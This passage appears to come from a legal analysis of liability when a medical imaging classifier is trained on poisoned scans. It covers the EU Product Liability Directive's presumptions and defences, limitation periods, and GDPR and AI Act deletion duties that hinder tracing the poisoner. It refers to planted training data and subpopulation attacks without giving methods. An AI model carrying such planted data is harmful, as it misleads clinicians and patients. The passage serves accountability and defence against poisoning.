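In a technically complex case where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court will also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely. The operator can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and a good training record could help it do so.

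The presumptions make it easier to hold the operator liable, but they don't identify the hospital whose scans made the classifier defective. Once the operator has paid the patient, the Directive lets it seek to recover the money, under national law, from other firms liable for the same damage. These include the manufacturer of a component whose defect made the product defective. A component can be intangible, but the Directive's articles don't specify whether training data counts as one. If it doesn't, the operator would have to rely on its contract with the hospitals or on other national law.

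If a court treated the scans as a component, a hospital could be liable even though an intruder had planted them in its archive, because this liability doesn't depend on fault. Tracing the data to the hospital might therefore be nearly enough to establish liability. The hospital would have a defence if the operator's own instructions were the cause, such as a rule in its labelling guide that radiologists should mark a rare tumour as benign. It could also argue that its scans were unusual but genuine, and therefore not defective.

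Patients can also claim the full amount from any one of several liable firms. If the ten hospitals had developed the classifier together, a court might treat each as its manufacturer. An honest hospital could then have to pay the whole €300,000 and would need evidence against the poisoner to get the money back. Traceback would mainly benefit that hospital by providing this evidence, which is a more modest aim than deterring attackers.

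The operator has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Well-hidden poison, such as the preferences planted by Draganov and colleagues, might qualify. But the relevant time includes the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example because it can supply updates. The defence could therefore weaken as researchers develop better ways to find planted data. Member states can keep existing laws that remove this defence for all products, and can otherwise remove it for specific categories.

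### Records that the law may want deleted

Patients can sue long after a model is trained. They generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible, but must sue within ten years of the product reaching the market. That ten-year limit can extend to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. For a classifier that goes on sale in January 2027, those limits fall in 2037 and 2052. An operator that wants to defend itself or recover its costs therefore has a reason to keep the training record for at least ten years.

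Data-protection law can require operators to delete data they might need for tracing. The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, broadly allows firms to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a specified purpose, and in many cases lets people demand its erasure. Its exceptions for legal claims may not justify keeping 50,000 patients' scans for a decade in case somebody sues. The Product Liability Directive leaves data-protection law unaffected, and so does the AI Act, with limited exceptions. An operator therefore can't assume that a possible lawsuit overrides its duty to delete.

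The AI Act has its own deletion rule in Article 4a, which the Omnibus added. The article allows providers to use sensitive personal data, such as data about ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and they can't give other parties access. Suppose the operator used such data to check whether the classifier missed more tumours in one ethnic group. An outside auditor who later suspected a subpopulation attack on that group couldn't see the data, even if the operator still had it.

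Rose and colleagues' compressed training record is only a partial answer, because data-protection law may also apply to the record if someone could link it to a patient.

The disclosure rules still leave operators a reason to delete training records early. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so an operator with no training record has less to hand over. But it also has less evidence to rebut a presumption, and may be unable to show which hospital should share the cost. An operator therefore has more reason to delete the record if it suspects the record would show its own mistakes than if it suspects a hospital was at fault.

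A hospital that erased even one scan at a patient's request would fail Arc's check. A separate commitment for each scan would let the hospital prove that the others are unchanged, but it would need 5,000 commitments instead of one. The auditor would also have to confirm that the patient had asked for the erasure, because a guilty hospital could otherwise claim that patients had requested the erasure of every scan it wanted to hide.
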